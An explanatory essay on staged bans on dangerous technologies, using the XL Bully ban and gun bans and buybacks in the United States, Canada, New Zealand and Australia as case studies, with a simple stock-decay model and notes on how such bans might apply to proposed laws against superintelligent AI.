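# Staged bans on dangerous technologies, and how they could apply to advanced AI

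## What a staged ban is and which acts it can forbid

A staged ban is a prohibition whose parts take effect at different times, for different acts, actors, quantities or capability levels. A government might stop shops selling a product this year and stop people owning it next year. An outright ban covers the whole activity from the day it takes effect. Governments have used both kinds against weapons, chemicals and dangerous animals. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans on the most powerful forms of artificial intelligence (AI).

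Governments stage bans mostly for practical reasons. People already own the technology or earn a living from it, or no agency is ready to police it, so governments start with the part they can manage now. The early part may fail before the rest takes effect, so the choice of which acts to ban first matters a good deal.

### The chain of acts

A hazardous product usually passes through a chain of acts: research, production, import, sale, possession and use. A law can forbid any one of these and leave the others lawful.

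A ban on research applies before the technology exists. It is probably the hardest ban to write, because the same experiment can also serve harmless purposes. A ban on production stops new units from being made domestically, and a ban on import stops foreign units from replacing them. A ban on sale normally has to cover gifts and exchanges, or sellers will disguise sales as gifts.

A supply ban forbids making, importing, selling or transferring a thing, but lets existing owners keep and use it. A possession ban forbids owning or keeping the thing, including copies acquired lawfully before the ban. A use ban forbids using it but may leave making and owning it lawful. For example, a driver may own a phone but not hold it while driving. A possession ban usually takes far more police work to enforce than a supply ban, because makers and importers tend to be few and easy to find, while owners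 can number in the tens of thousands and keep the thing at home.

The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, a British statute against dogs bred for fighting, covers most of the chain in a single section. One subsection forbids anyone to breed, sell, exchange, advertise or give away a dog of a listed type. It also restricts use by forbidding owners to abandon such a dog or let it into a public place without a muzzle and lead. The next subsection forbids possession, but only after a date that a minister sets. Dogs have no research stage to forbid. The British list leaves out import, but The Munster Express' *Over 1,000 complaints relating to animal control* describes an Irish ban of October 2024 on importing, breeding, selling or rehoming one type of dog.

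A law can also restrict a banned technology's precursors, which are the resources, capabilities or lines of research that bring it closer. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted to address superintelligence, seeks an international agreement that would cover precursors too.

Possessing an AI model mostly means having a very large file. The file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, and training is the process that sets them. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it on suitable computers without further help from the company that made it.

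### Four ways to divide a ban

Dividing a ban by act means forbidding one link of the chain before another, as the dog law does with breeding and possession.

A ban can also treat actors differently, for example by binding companies before private persons, or large firms before small ones. California's AI safety law of 2025, SB 53, makes a similar distinction, though it imposes duties on developers rather than a ban. As the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described the bill, developers that make less than $500 million face lighter requirements. Covering only some actors at first gives the authorities fewer parties to watch, but a small actor may be able to do the dangerous thing just as well as a large one.

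Division by quantity sets a ceiling, which a government can lower over time to zero. The quantity has to be measurable, and the law needs a rule against splitting one large stock into several small ones. In AI the quantity is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rough estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Many laws use training compute as a threshold, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

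The remaining way is to set a capability threshold, so that the ban covers anything that can do a certain thing, regardless of size. This comes closest to targeting the danger, but it requires a test, and a finished system can be tested only after somebody has built it.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one such threshold. It means AI that exceeds human ability in most fields or could overpower human authorities, but each law or proposal defines it differently. The American bill, as summarised in Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The British bill, quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers only systems that can seriously damage national security by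 defeating or evading the human authorities.

These definitions differ widely. A system that merely equals people at most mental work could fall under the American ban and escape the British one. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which applies to a different British bill, uses another definition of superintelligence, covering systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". Read literally, this definition covers only systems capable of all three.

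### The order of the steps

In the most common picture of a staged ban, the government restricts supply first. It stops new units from entering the market, then either lets the existing stock shrink or bans possession later. This gives owners time to adjust, but a long notice period also encourages a rush of purchases before the ban takes effect. Supply-first bans often include grandfathering, which lets people keep, and sometimes resell, what they owned before the ban.

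A use-first ban starts by forbidding use, the act that causes the harm, and still allows people to make and own the technology. It suits technologies that are dangerous only in certain settings. It offers little protection when a single use could cause a catastrophe, because the authorities learn of the violation only after the harm is done.

Banning everything at once leaves people no time to stockpile. It also makes every existing owner an offender immediately, unless the government pairs the ban with an amnesty or a buyback.

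A pause until rules exist is different again because it ends with an event rather than on a set date. Sanders and Casar would combine such a pause with a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. If the regulator were slow to start, the pause would last longer, whereas an ordinary staged ban would go unenforced.

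### Three dates that are easy to confuse

A legislature may pass a ban on one day, but the ban may start on another and become enforceable on a third. The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* received royal assent, the formal last step in passing it, on 25 July 1991. It was wholly in force on 12 August, but its ban on possession applied only after 30 November, the day the minister had appointed.

Enforcing a ban requires an enforcement body, an organisation with the staff, powers and duty to detect breaches and act on them. For dogs this was simple, because the police and the courts already existed. If a ban begins before its penalties, enforcement powers or enforcement body are in place, the time in between is called the enforcement gap. Some supply bans have started with a long gap. Agreements between countries also need verification, which means checking by inspection or measurement that the parties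 are complying.

### A worked example: the XL Bully ban in England and Wales

The XL Bully is a large, heavily built type of dog. Ministers added it to the 1991 Act's list after a rise in dog attacks in which the government judged the type to be disproportionately involved. The case is a useful example because its two steps, a month apart, are easy to see, though a dog is not a technology and the case settles nothing about AI.

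| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | The environment secretary signed the order that added the XL Bully to the list |
| 14 November 2023 | Applications for exemption and compensation opened |
| 31 December 2023 | The ban on breeding, selling, giving away and abandoning began, and muzzles and leads became compulsory in public |
| 31 January 2024 | Online applications for exemption closed at noon |
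| 1 February 2024 | Possession without a certificate of exemption became an offence |
| 15 March 2024 | Last day to claim compensation |

The ban needed little new legislation. *The Dangerous Dogs (Designated Types) (England and Wales) Order 2023* has three short articles. One names the type, and another replaces the old possession date of 30 November 1991 with 31 January 2024 for these dogs only. Parliament had allowed for this in 1991 by letting ministers set a later possession date for newly listed types.

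Sales and gifts stayed lawful for two months after the minister signed the order. During that time, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) told breeders to stop breeding XL Bullies and owners to start muzzle training (*Coverage of XL Bully announcement*, 2023). From 31 December, an owner could not sell the dog or give it away within the country. For another month, though, the 1991 Act still allowed a sale or gift if the purpose was to get the dog out of the United Kingdom before the possession ban.

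Otherwise the owner could either apply to keep the dog or have a vet put it down and claim compensation, as the government explained in *Transition period for XL Bully owners begins* (2023). Under *The Dangerous Dogs (Compensation and Exemption Schemes) (England and Wales) Order 2023*, private owners, licensed breeders and pet businesses could claim £100 for each dog and £100 towards the cost of euthanasia. Other organisations could claim only the £100 for euthanasia, which is a small example of division by actor.

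Exemption cost £92.40, and only a person aged 16 or over could apply. In return for the certificate, the order required the owner to:

- microchip and neuter the dog, and send Defra proof of neutering by a deadline that depended on the dog's age
- hold insurance against the dog killing or injuring someone
- keep the dog muzzled and on a lead in public, and in secure conditions that prevent its escape
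- keep it at the owner's own address, except for up to 30 days a year
- report a change of address, and the dog's death or export
- show the certificate within five days, and let an officer read the microchip, on request.

An owner who breaks a condition loses the exemption. This is strict grandfathering, since the owner may keep the dog until it dies but may never pass it on. Applications have closed, and according to *Ban on XL Bully dogs*, the government's current guidance, only a court order can now create a new exemption.

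Far more people registered than the government had expected. Defra's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026) puts the number at over 57,000 and concedes that the evidence behind the original estimate was limited. Owners claimed compensation for only 406 dogs, about one for every 140 registered. Nearly all the owners who came forward took the cheap, lawful option of keeping their dogs. The number who never came forward is unknown and cannot be worked out from the register.

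The number of XL Bullies registered as exempt fell by only about 1.5% in a little over a year. Defra counted 56,665 on 5 January 2025, in a reply to an information request (2025), and 55,837 on 22 January 2026, in its *Request for information* (2026). The later count leaves out dogs that have died or gone abroad, but Defra does not mention removing dogs whose owners broke a condition.

The police had the legal power to act on a breach of either step from its first day, and City of Wolverhampton Council tells owners that they must prove a dog is not of a banned type. Practical support for enforcement came later. Defra gave the police £9.5 million for kennels and veterinary care, and it has since upgraded its database so that officers can see the records of registered dogs in real time.

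The conditions also changed. The only company offering the compulsory insurance withdrew from the market, and the government dropped the requirement from 1 July 2026, as it explained in *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026). From 1 November 2026, a new condition bars owners from leaving a child under 12 close to an exempt dog at home without an adult present.

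It was also hard to decide which dogs the ban covered. An adult male must stand at least 51 cm tall and an adult female 48 cm, and the dog must also have a substantial number of the type's physical features, according to Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Dangerous and banned dogs*. Height is easy to measure, but the other features call for judgement, and a puppy has not yet grown into either. The council advised unsure owners to apply for a certificate anyway, so the register probably holds some dogs that the ban never covered. Their owners could not leave the scheme until October 2026, when Defra began to accept requests to withdraw certificates, according to Vet Times' *XL bully certificate withdrawal scheme welcomed* (2026). An owner who withdraws the certificate for a dog that turns out to be an XL Bully commits an offence and cannot get the certificate back.

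Scotland took the same two steps in the same order, but more than five months apart. Its supply ban began on 23 February 2024, and The Kennel Club's *XL Bully ban* gives 1 August 2024 as the start of the ban on owning an XL Bully without a certificate.

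## Banning supply first and waiting for existing stock to shrink

Governments usually start with supply because it is easier to police than ownership. In 2022, Canada had 4,091 licensed firearms businesses and 2,272,760 people with a firearms licence, or about 556 licence holders per business, according to the *Commissioner of Firearms 2022 Report* by the RCMP, the national police. Inspectors can also check a business without searching anyone's home.

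A supply ban also takes no property, so the government owes no compensation and owners have less reason to fight the law. Congress exempted existing guns from the 1994 US assault weapons ban "as a matter of equity", according to Roth and Koper's study for the Justice Department, *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (1999). Owners may even profit, because cutting off new supply tends to raise the value of what they already have.

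The drawback is delay, because the products people already own disappear only as fast as they break, wear out or get thrown away.

### The stock model

A one-line model gives a sense of how long this takes:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − d) + F

Here d is the share of the stock that people lose or scrap each year. F is leakage, the number of new items that still arrive each year through smuggling, illegal manufacture or exceptions in the law.

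If a stock starts at 1,000,000 items, with an annual loss rate of 5% and no leakage, it falls to 950,000 after one year and 902,500 after two. After t years it is 1,000,000 × 0.95^t, so it halves in ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years.

Suppose people see the ban coming and buy enough to raise the stock by 20%. The ban then starts with 1,200,000 items, and the stock takes about 3.6 years to fall back to a million (ln 1.2 ÷ −ln 0.95).

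Leakage keeps the stock from shrinking to zero. The stock falls only until yearly losses equal yearly arrivals, so it levels off at F ÷ d, where F is the number of items that leak in each year and d is the fraction of the stock lost each year. With leakage of 10,000 a year and a loss rate of 5%, it levels off at 200,000 items.

| Case, starting from 1,000,000 items | Years until 500,000 remain | Stock in the long run |
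|---|---|---|
| 5% lost a year | 13.5 | 0 |
| The same, after a 20% buying rush | 17.1 | 0 |
| 5% lost a year, 10,000 leak in | 19.1 | 200,000 |
| The same, after a 20% buying rush | 23.5 | 200,000 |
| 1% lost a year | 69 | 0 |
| 1% lost a year, 10,000 leak in | never | 1,000,000 |

The loss rate matters most. If only 1% of a durable product's stock is lost each year, the same 20% rush causes a delay of about 18 years instead of 3.6, and leakage of 10,000 a year is enough to stop the stock from shrinking. AI models are the extreme case because files do not wear out.

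The model leaves out two important things. It treats d and F as fixed, although a ban can change both by raising prices, which leads owners to take better care of what they have and gives smugglers more to gain. It also counts all items equally no matter who holds them, although a gun in a collector's safe is less dangerous than the same gun in a robber's pocket.

### American machine guns since 1986

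Since 1934, Americans have needed federal permission to own a machine gun, a weapon that keeps firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger down. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 closed the civilian market to machine guns made or imported after 19 May 1986, according to a 2026 proposed rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Civilians may still buy and sell older machine guns with federal approval.

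This is close to an ideal test of a supply ban, because the government already had a register when the ban began. Makers must register a new weapon by the close of the next business day after making it (California Attorney General, 2026). To pass off a new gun as an old one, a maker would need an old registration for it.

Even so, the stock has hardly shrunk. The Truth About Guns, a gun news site, published ATF figures that a collectors' association had obtained. In February 2016 the register held 175,977 machine guns that civilians could buy and sell, down from a little over 182,000 about ten years earlier. At that rate of loss, roughly 0.3% a year, the stock would take about two centuries to halve. Corrections to the register may explain part of the fall.

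The same figures include 297,667 machine guns under the 1986 restrictions, which only public bodies and specially licensed businesses may hold. Because the ban exempted these holders, their stock could keep growing, and it is now larger than the stock the ban froze.

Prices did rise. An M16 rifle that cost about $1,200 in 1986 now sells for $25,000 to $40,000, and a MAC-10 has gone from $400 to between $8,000 and $12,000, according to Boise Gun Club's *Machine Gun Ban (1986)*. These figures come from one club rather than a market survey. General consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1986, so the real increase would be about seven- to elevenfold. Few people scrap a rifle worth that much, which probably helps explain why the loss rate is so low.

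The freeze seems to have kept machine guns away from most people by making them expensive, while the number of guns stayed nearly the same. It is harder to say how much crime the freeze prevented. Roth and Koper note that criminals rarely use machine guns, but credit the 1934 restrictions for this. The 1986 law froze a small, registered stock that was already tightly controlled.

### The American assault weapons ban, 1994 to 2004

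The next American ban was on guns that already existed in much larger numbers and were not listed in any register. From 13 September 1994, federal law forbade anyone to make, transfer or possess certain semiautomatic guns, which fire one bullet for each pull of the trigger and reload themselves. The ban covered 18 named models and variations, as well as other semiautomatics with at least two military-style features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. The law also banned most magazines that hold more than ten rounds.

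Despite the word "possess", this was a supply ban, and anything made before the cut-off stayed legal to own and sell. According to *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), Americans then owned more than 1.5 million of the banned guns, and about 25 million of the large magazines were available. An early draft of the law would have required people to register later sales of the exempt guns, but legislators dropped that requirement to win support.

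The buying rush began while Congress was still debating. Dealers and collectors expected the guns to become collectors' items, and prices rose by 50% or more. Manufacturers responded by increasing output of five groups of these guns, including their legal substitutes, from an average of 91,000 a year in 1989–1993 to about 204,000 in 1994, according to Roth and Koper's estimates. The extra 113,000 guns amount to about 8% of the stock. In the model, with a 5% annual loss rate, they would delay the shrinking of the stock by about a year and a half.

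Prices then fell within months, because the manufacturers had made more guns than speculators wanted. At first, fewer of these guns turned up in crime, even though the stock was larger and cheaper. Police requests to trace assault weapons fell by 20% from 1994 to 1995, while all trace requests fell by 11%. In St. Louis and Boston, where the figures cover every gun the police recovered, the share that were assault weapons fell by 29% and 24% respectively. Roth and Koper suggest that dealers and collectors were holding the surplus, at least for the time being.

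Koper and colleagues found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% across six localities over the years to 2003, a longer decline than they had expected. Most of the decline was in the use of assault pistols. Criminal use of assault rifles did not clearly fall, perhaps because buyers could easily get near-identical legal versions.

The ban on large magazines was more important than the ban on assault weapons, but it was less successful. Before 1994, guns with large magazines made up 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime, while assault weapons made up about 2% in most studies. Koper and colleagues found that criminal use of guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s in the four places they examined.

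Imports help to explain this. The exemption covered old magazines from abroad as well as those already in the country, so importers could keep bringing them in if they certified that the magazines predated the ban. American officials had no good way to check. About 4.7 million arrived between 1995 and 2000, an average of nearly 790,000 a year, though most came in 1999. If Americans lost 5% of their magazines a year (nobody has measured the true rate), imports on that scale would hold the stock at nearly 16 million for as long as foreign supplies lasted. Those supplies might have lasted a long time, because by 2000 importers had permission to bring in 47.2 million magazines, although some may have asked for more than they could find.

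A few signs pointed to a slow effect. In Baltimore, the share of recovered guns with large magazines was 24% lower in 2002 and 2003 than in the year before the ban. But the share had not fallen among guns linked to violent crimes.

Koper and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in American gun violence. They thought that renewing it might eventually prevent up to 5% of gunshot injuries and deaths, and probably fewer. Congress did not renew the ban, and it expired on 13 September 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). Ten years is short for a law of this kind. Even with 5% of the stock lost each year, no rush and no imports, about 60% of the original stock would have remained when the ban ended.

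### Canada's handgun freeze

Canada restricted handguns in steps in 2022. On 30 May the government announced a bill to stop people buying, selling, transferring or importing them. It acted before Parliament passed the bill, banning most imports from 19 August and freezing transfers from 21 October. CTV News' *Canada's interim import ban on handguns takes effect today* described the import ban as a way to speed up the cap on numbers. After the announcement, buyers had 81 days to import handguns and 144 days to buy them from one another.

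Canadians used the time before the proposed freeze to buy handguns. A buyer in British Columbia went from store to store and struggled to find one in stock, according to an Agence France-Presse story in Firstpost, *Sale of handgun soar in Canada after Justin Trudeau proposes freeze* (2022). CTV News' *‘Never seen this kind of rush’* reports that a shop owner in Lethbridge, Alberta, sold more than half a dozen in the first two hours of a business day and said he had seen nothing like it in 40 years.

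Nationally, the authorities received 246,058 requests to transfer handguns between 23 May and 27 September, far more than they could process at their normal speed, according to the official text of the freeze, Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Firearms Act* (2022). That equals about 22% of the 1.1 million handguns registered in 2020.

The government said that most of the requests behind that 22% were for exchanges between people, businesses and museums inside Canada, and that few involved newly made or imported guns. Some handguns presumably went from shops to homes, which matters for safety, but the total number in the country did not rise by a fifth, so it would be a mistake to put the 22% into the model as a buying rush.

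Canada's grandfathering of handguns is also stricter than American grandfathering of machine guns. Owners may keep and use their handguns but may not pass them on, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), with exceptions for certain businesses, elite sport shooters and people who carry a handgun for their work. Most Canadian handguns should therefore leave private hands when their current owners die or give up their licences, whereas an American machine gun can pass from one private owner to the next indefinitely.

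The decline has been small so far. Canada had 1,285,832 registered firearms in 2022 and 1,269,076 in 2024, according to the RCMP's *Commissioner of Firearms 2024 Report* and its predecessor. That is a fall of 1.3% in two years, and at that rate the stock would take about a century to halve. The totals include some guns that are not handguns, and TheGunBlog.ca (2024), an advocacy blog, quotes an RCMP figure of 1,296,221 for 2023 that covers only individuals. Changes in what the police count could easily hide a movement this small.

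The freeze looks better when compared with the earlier trend. The number of registered handguns grew by 71% between 2010 and 2020, or about 5.5% a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Temporary ban on importation of handguns into Canada now in effect* (2022). The government said it aimed to stop that growth, and the registered total has stopped growing. It is uncertain how much growth the freeze prevented, since TheGunBlog.ca also reports that registrations rose by only 4.9% in total over the five years to 2023.

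None of these figures cover smuggled guns, the obvious source of leakage into Canada. Guns from the lawful stock are used in crime too. The vast majority of the crime guns that the RCMP traced to a source in 2023 and 2024 came from within Canada, as did a substantial number of the traced handguns, according to Global News' *Most traced crime guns sourced within Canada, RCMP reports say*. This is a reason to want a smaller lawful stock, but it also means that some of the guns people were allowed to keep will do harm while the stock shrinks.

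### Objections and replies

Advance notice set off the rushes to stockpile in 1994 and 2022. It also caused imports of several assault rifles to surge in 1989, before an American import ban. Koper and colleagues warn that merely debating a wider ban would probably raise production again.

The usual reply is that the ban should take effect as soon as the government announces it. Canada tried something like this in October 2022. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights complained in *Handgun Freeze secretly implemented* (2022) that the transfer freeze had begun more than eight hours before ministers told the public, with no notice to retailers. The surprise came too late to help much, because people had known since May that a freeze was coming. The import ban did not depend on the bill, so ministers could perhaps have started it on 30 May and closed off new supply before the rush began.

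A legislature has a harder time because it debates in public. It could still set the cut-off at the day a bill is introduced, so that anything made during the debate gets no exemption. Manufacturers would then have little reason to increase output. But this works only if officials can tell when an item was made. The 1994 law required manufacturers to put serial numbers on new large magazines, but officials still couldn't tell when unmarked magazines arriving from abroad had been made.

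Manufacturers can redesign a product just enough to fall outside a ban's definition. Before the 1994 US assault weapons ban, Intratec made the TEC-9, the assault weapon that criminals used most often. Afterwards it sold the AB-10, short for "after ban", which lacked the threaded barrel and barrel shroud but was otherwise the same gun and could take the old 32-round magazines. The Violence Policy Center, a gun control group, notes that the snipers who killed ten people around Washington in October 2002 used a "post-ban" rifle. Opponents of the ban argued that the listed features were mostly cosmetic, so the law had never singled out an especially dangerous kind of gun.

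The natural answer is a broader definition, which works best when it describes what makes the product dangerous. A ten-round limit on magazines is harder to design around than a rule about bayonet mounts, which manufacturers can easily leave off. In 1998 the Clinton administration took this approach to imports, banning 58 more foreign rifles because they could accept large military magazines. The import ban did not cover American manufacturers, and in 1999 they made more legal AR-15-type rifles than they had made of all versions combined in 1994. Koper and colleagues suggest that the ban may have pushed buyers towards the American rifles.

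Broader definitions lose votes, however. An earlier version of the 1994 bill covered "substantial substitutes" for the named guns, but legislators narrowed it to exact copies to widen support. Officials cannot always broaden a narrow law later. Bump stocks let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, and in 2018 ATF classified them as machine guns. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the agency had exceeded its authority. Within months, one manufacturer was selling bump stocks again, according to The Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry.

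The objection that supply bans work slowly is mostly right. The two registers show losses of well under 1% a year, compared with 5% in the worked example. A supply ban on durable goods probably won't remove them within a decade or two.

A ban on new supply can help even while the existing stock remains large, for two reasons. First, access can fall long before the stock does. Machine guns became too expensive for most buyers, and assault pistols turned up less often in crime while millions of exempt guns and magazines remained legal. Second, a ban on a fast-growing product prevents future stock. If the number in circulation grows by 5.5% a year, it doubles in about 13 years, so holding it level for that long prevents as many additional items as existed at the start. This second reason is strongest when the government acts early, while the stock is still small.

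A government can also make the existing stock shrink faster. It can forbid owners to transfer what they own, as Canada did with handguns, or buy the stock back, as Canada set out to do after banning many rifles in 2020.

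## Moving from a supply ban to a ban on ownership

A government that doesn't want to wait decades for the existing stock to wear out has to make ownership an offence too. It then has to deal with thousands of people who bought the item legally, most of whom never did any harm with it.

### The tools of the second step

Most governments that move from a supply ban to a ban on ownership use similar tools in roughly the same order. New Zealand's 2019 ban on most semi-automatic guns is the best documented example, thanks to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020).

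Owners first need to be told what the ban covers and when it starts. The New Zealand police phoned people with a special licence for military-style guns, and their helpline took more than 30,000 calls. Canada did less well in a trial in Nova Scotia, which collected 25 guns in six weeks, according to CityNews' *Ottawa says 25 banned guns were collected and destroyed in buyback pilot* (2026). The Canadian government concluded that owners needed clearer instructions and more time to come forward.

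An amnesty is a fixed period during which owners can come forward without being prosecuted. New Zealand's amnesty also covered guns held by people without a licence and guns that were already illegal, though the government paid nothing for them. These made up about 9% of the guns collected.

Some owners have a good reason to keep what is banned, so the law usually offers an exemption. In England and Wales, nearly any owner of an XL Bully could get an exemption. New Zealand's exemption for banned guns was narrow, covering uses such as pest control, collections and museums, and applicants were charged NZ$204. By February 2020 the police had received 1,750 applications, approved 611 and refused 117. Owners could also have a gunsmith permanently alter a gun to comply with the law, with a subsidy of up to NZ$300.

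Compensation encourages people to comply and pays them for property they acquired lawfully. New Zealand based the price for each gun model on its market value just before March 2019. It paid 95% of that base price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. The first price list covered 314 models and the last covered 454, because officials kept learning of more guns.

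Collecting banned items from their owners takes a lot of staff and money. The New Zealand police held 605 local events to collect banned guns, and each typically needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. A machine disabled every gun on the spot by bending it in three places. The police first estimated that running the scheme would cost NZ$18 million, but later raised this to NZ$35 million, on top of about NZ$120 million in compensation.

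When the amnesty ends, the police can prosecute anyone who still has the banned item without permission. In New Zealand the maximum sentence is five years in prison. But the police have to find these people first, which is difficult without a list of who owned what.

### New Zealand in 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later the New Zealand government issued an order that moved many semi-automatic guns into the military-style class, which people could own only with a special endorsement on their licence. The order almost immediately stopped ordinary licence holders from buying these guns, leaving little time for a buying rush like the one before Canada's handgun freeze.

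Parliament passed the full ban on 11 April, with only one member determined to vote against it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *So near but so far from unanimity on firearms reform*. The ban took effect the next day, but the amnesty protected existing owners. The buyback opened on 20 June and ended with the amnesty on 20 December, about nine months after the first order.

When the buyback closed, the government reported that people had handed in 56,250 guns and that approved gunsmiths had altered another 2,717, according to Scoop's *Gun buyback over, next phase underway*. By 13 February 2020 the combined total had reached 61,332. A few owners remained covered by the amnesty after the deadline. New Zealand Police's *2019 Firearm law changes (Arms Amendment Bill 2)* explains that these were people who had applied in time and were waiting for a decision.

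### Why nobody knows how many owners complied

The compliance rate is a simple fraction:

compliance rate = banned guns handed in or altered ÷ banned guns that existed when the ban began

New Zealand knows how many banned guns were handed in, but not how many people owned in the first place. It once had a register of firearms, but 66% of the entries were wrong in some respect, and the government decided that maintaining it cost more than it was worth. From 1983 the country licensed owners but did not require them to register most guns.

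The police therefore had to estimate how many guns the ban covered. One estimate was 60,000 to 240,000, based on a total of 1.2 million guns of all kinds and the assumption that the ban covered 5% to 20% of them. Another, which used separate percentages for rifles and shotguns, was 54,910 to 172,525. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumed percentages.

| Assumed number of banned guns | Compliance rate | Guns still missing |
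|---|---|---|
| 54,910 | 112% | fewer than none |
| 60,000 | 102% | fewer than none |
| 172,525 | 36% | 111,193 |
| 240,000 | 26% | 178,668 |

A rate above 100% is impossible, so the two lowest estimates must be too low. Beyond that, the count of surrendered guns could mean anything from nearly full compliance to only a quarter of the guns being handed in. For this reason, the Auditor-General could not say whether the scheme had been good value for money.

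The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which the police hired to review the estimates, advised that confidence in any figure would stay low even after significant investment in more research. Import records did not separate banned guns from legal ones, and owners could turn one into the other by changing parts, such as the magazine. The police then stopped trying to work out a compliance rate, according to New Zealand Police's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*.

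Police seizures are also weak evidence about the missing guns. The Rotorua Daily Post (2023) reported that police had seized 117 prohibited firearms nationwide in three years. That might be a sizeable share of a small remaining stock or a tiny share of a huge one, and the number also depends on how hard the police were looking.

The police did have records for one group, the military-style guns that already needed the special endorsement. The records listed 15,037. By 20 February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009, and another 4,211 were going through the dealer buyback, an exemption application or a special valuation. Together these make up 95% of the recorded guns, though owners would legally keep some of the 4,211.

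Even this figure is uncertain. Earlier counts from the same records had put the total as low as 13,175, fewer than police later accounted for. The old system sometimes added a gun to the buyer's licence without removing it from the seller's. The Firearms Safety Authority (2026), which has regulated guns since 2022, says that many owners whom police followed up claimed to have made changes themselves, apparently altering their guns so that they no longer counted as military-style.

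Compliance was probably lower for the other banned guns, so the 95% should not be applied to them either. Owners of the recorded guns had passed extra checks and knew that the police had their names. An owner whose gun was not on any list could ignore the ban with much less risk.

New Zealand began building a full gun register in 2023 and expects to complete it in 2028. The register will help with future bans but cannot provide the missing figure for 2019, because few people will register a gun they own illegally. It has remained in place through a change of government and a new Arms Act, most of which took effect on 23 September 2026. The Act moved gun regulation to an agency separate from the police, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand's new firearms laws take effect* (2026).

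### Australia in 1996 and 1997

New Zealand took much of its plan from Australia, where a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, on 28 April 1996. Australia's federal government had no direct power over gun ownership, so it needed the states to act together. On 10 May all the states and territories accepted the National Firearms Agreement. They agreed to ban most civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns, to register every gun, and to license only people with a genuine reason to own one, which did not include self-defence.

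Australia's main buyback ran from October 1996 to September 1997 and took in about 650,000 guns. Researchers often describe this as a fifth of the national stock, but Australia had no complete register beforehand, so the fraction, like New Zealand's, depends on an estimate of the total.

The buyback removed certain types of gun but did not limit how many other guns a person could own. Australia now has about 4.1 million guns, more than at the time of the 1996 buyback, according to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026). Whether this increase matters depends on how dangerous the replacements are. A bolt-action rifle, for example, fires much more slowly than the guns Australia banned.

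In December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, New South Wales. One of them legally owned six guns, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns*. The state then introduced a staged ban by quantity, with a limit of four guns for most owners and ten for farmers and sport shooters. The limits already apply to people who want to buy another gun, but the state is still settling the rules for existing owners, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*.

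The new buyback opened in New South Wales on 2 November 2026. Owners gave up 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in 8,946 more, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together, these make up about 4% of the 274,000 guns the state could take in at most. This is weak evidence of how willing owners are to give up their guns, because only six police stations were taking guns in the first month and all appointments were taken. New South Wales registers its guns, so it should eventually be able to calculate the compliance rate that New Zealand could not.

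The 1996 agreement covered the whole country, but so far only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined the new national buyback.

### Did the Australian reforms save lives?

Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before the 1996 reforms, and they kept falling afterward. Researchers disagree about how much of the later fall the reforms caused.

In one of the first major studies, published in 2006, Simon Chapman and colleagues compared the trend in gun deaths from 1979 to 1996 with that from 1997 to 2003. Gun deaths fell by about 3% a year in the first period and about twice as fast in the second. They also counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the decade after.

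Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran reached a different conclusion in 2007 from much the same data. They used the years before the reforms to forecast what would have happened without them. Gun suicides were below the forecast, but the difference for gun homicides was small enough to be explained by chance. In 2010 Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi looked for sudden changes in figures going back to 1915, without specifying in their model when the reforms took place. They found little evidence that the reforms had an effect.

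Also in 2010, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared states. If the buyback itself saved lives, gun deaths should have fallen most in the states where people handed in the most guns per head. Leigh and Neill found this pattern and estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with a similar but much less certain effect on gun homicides.

Chapman returned to the question in 2016 with Philip Alpers and Michael Jones, using figures up to 2013. They again found that gun deaths fell faster after the reforms than before, but so did suicides and homicides without guns. They concluded that they could not tell whether the reforms had caused the faster fall in gun deaths.

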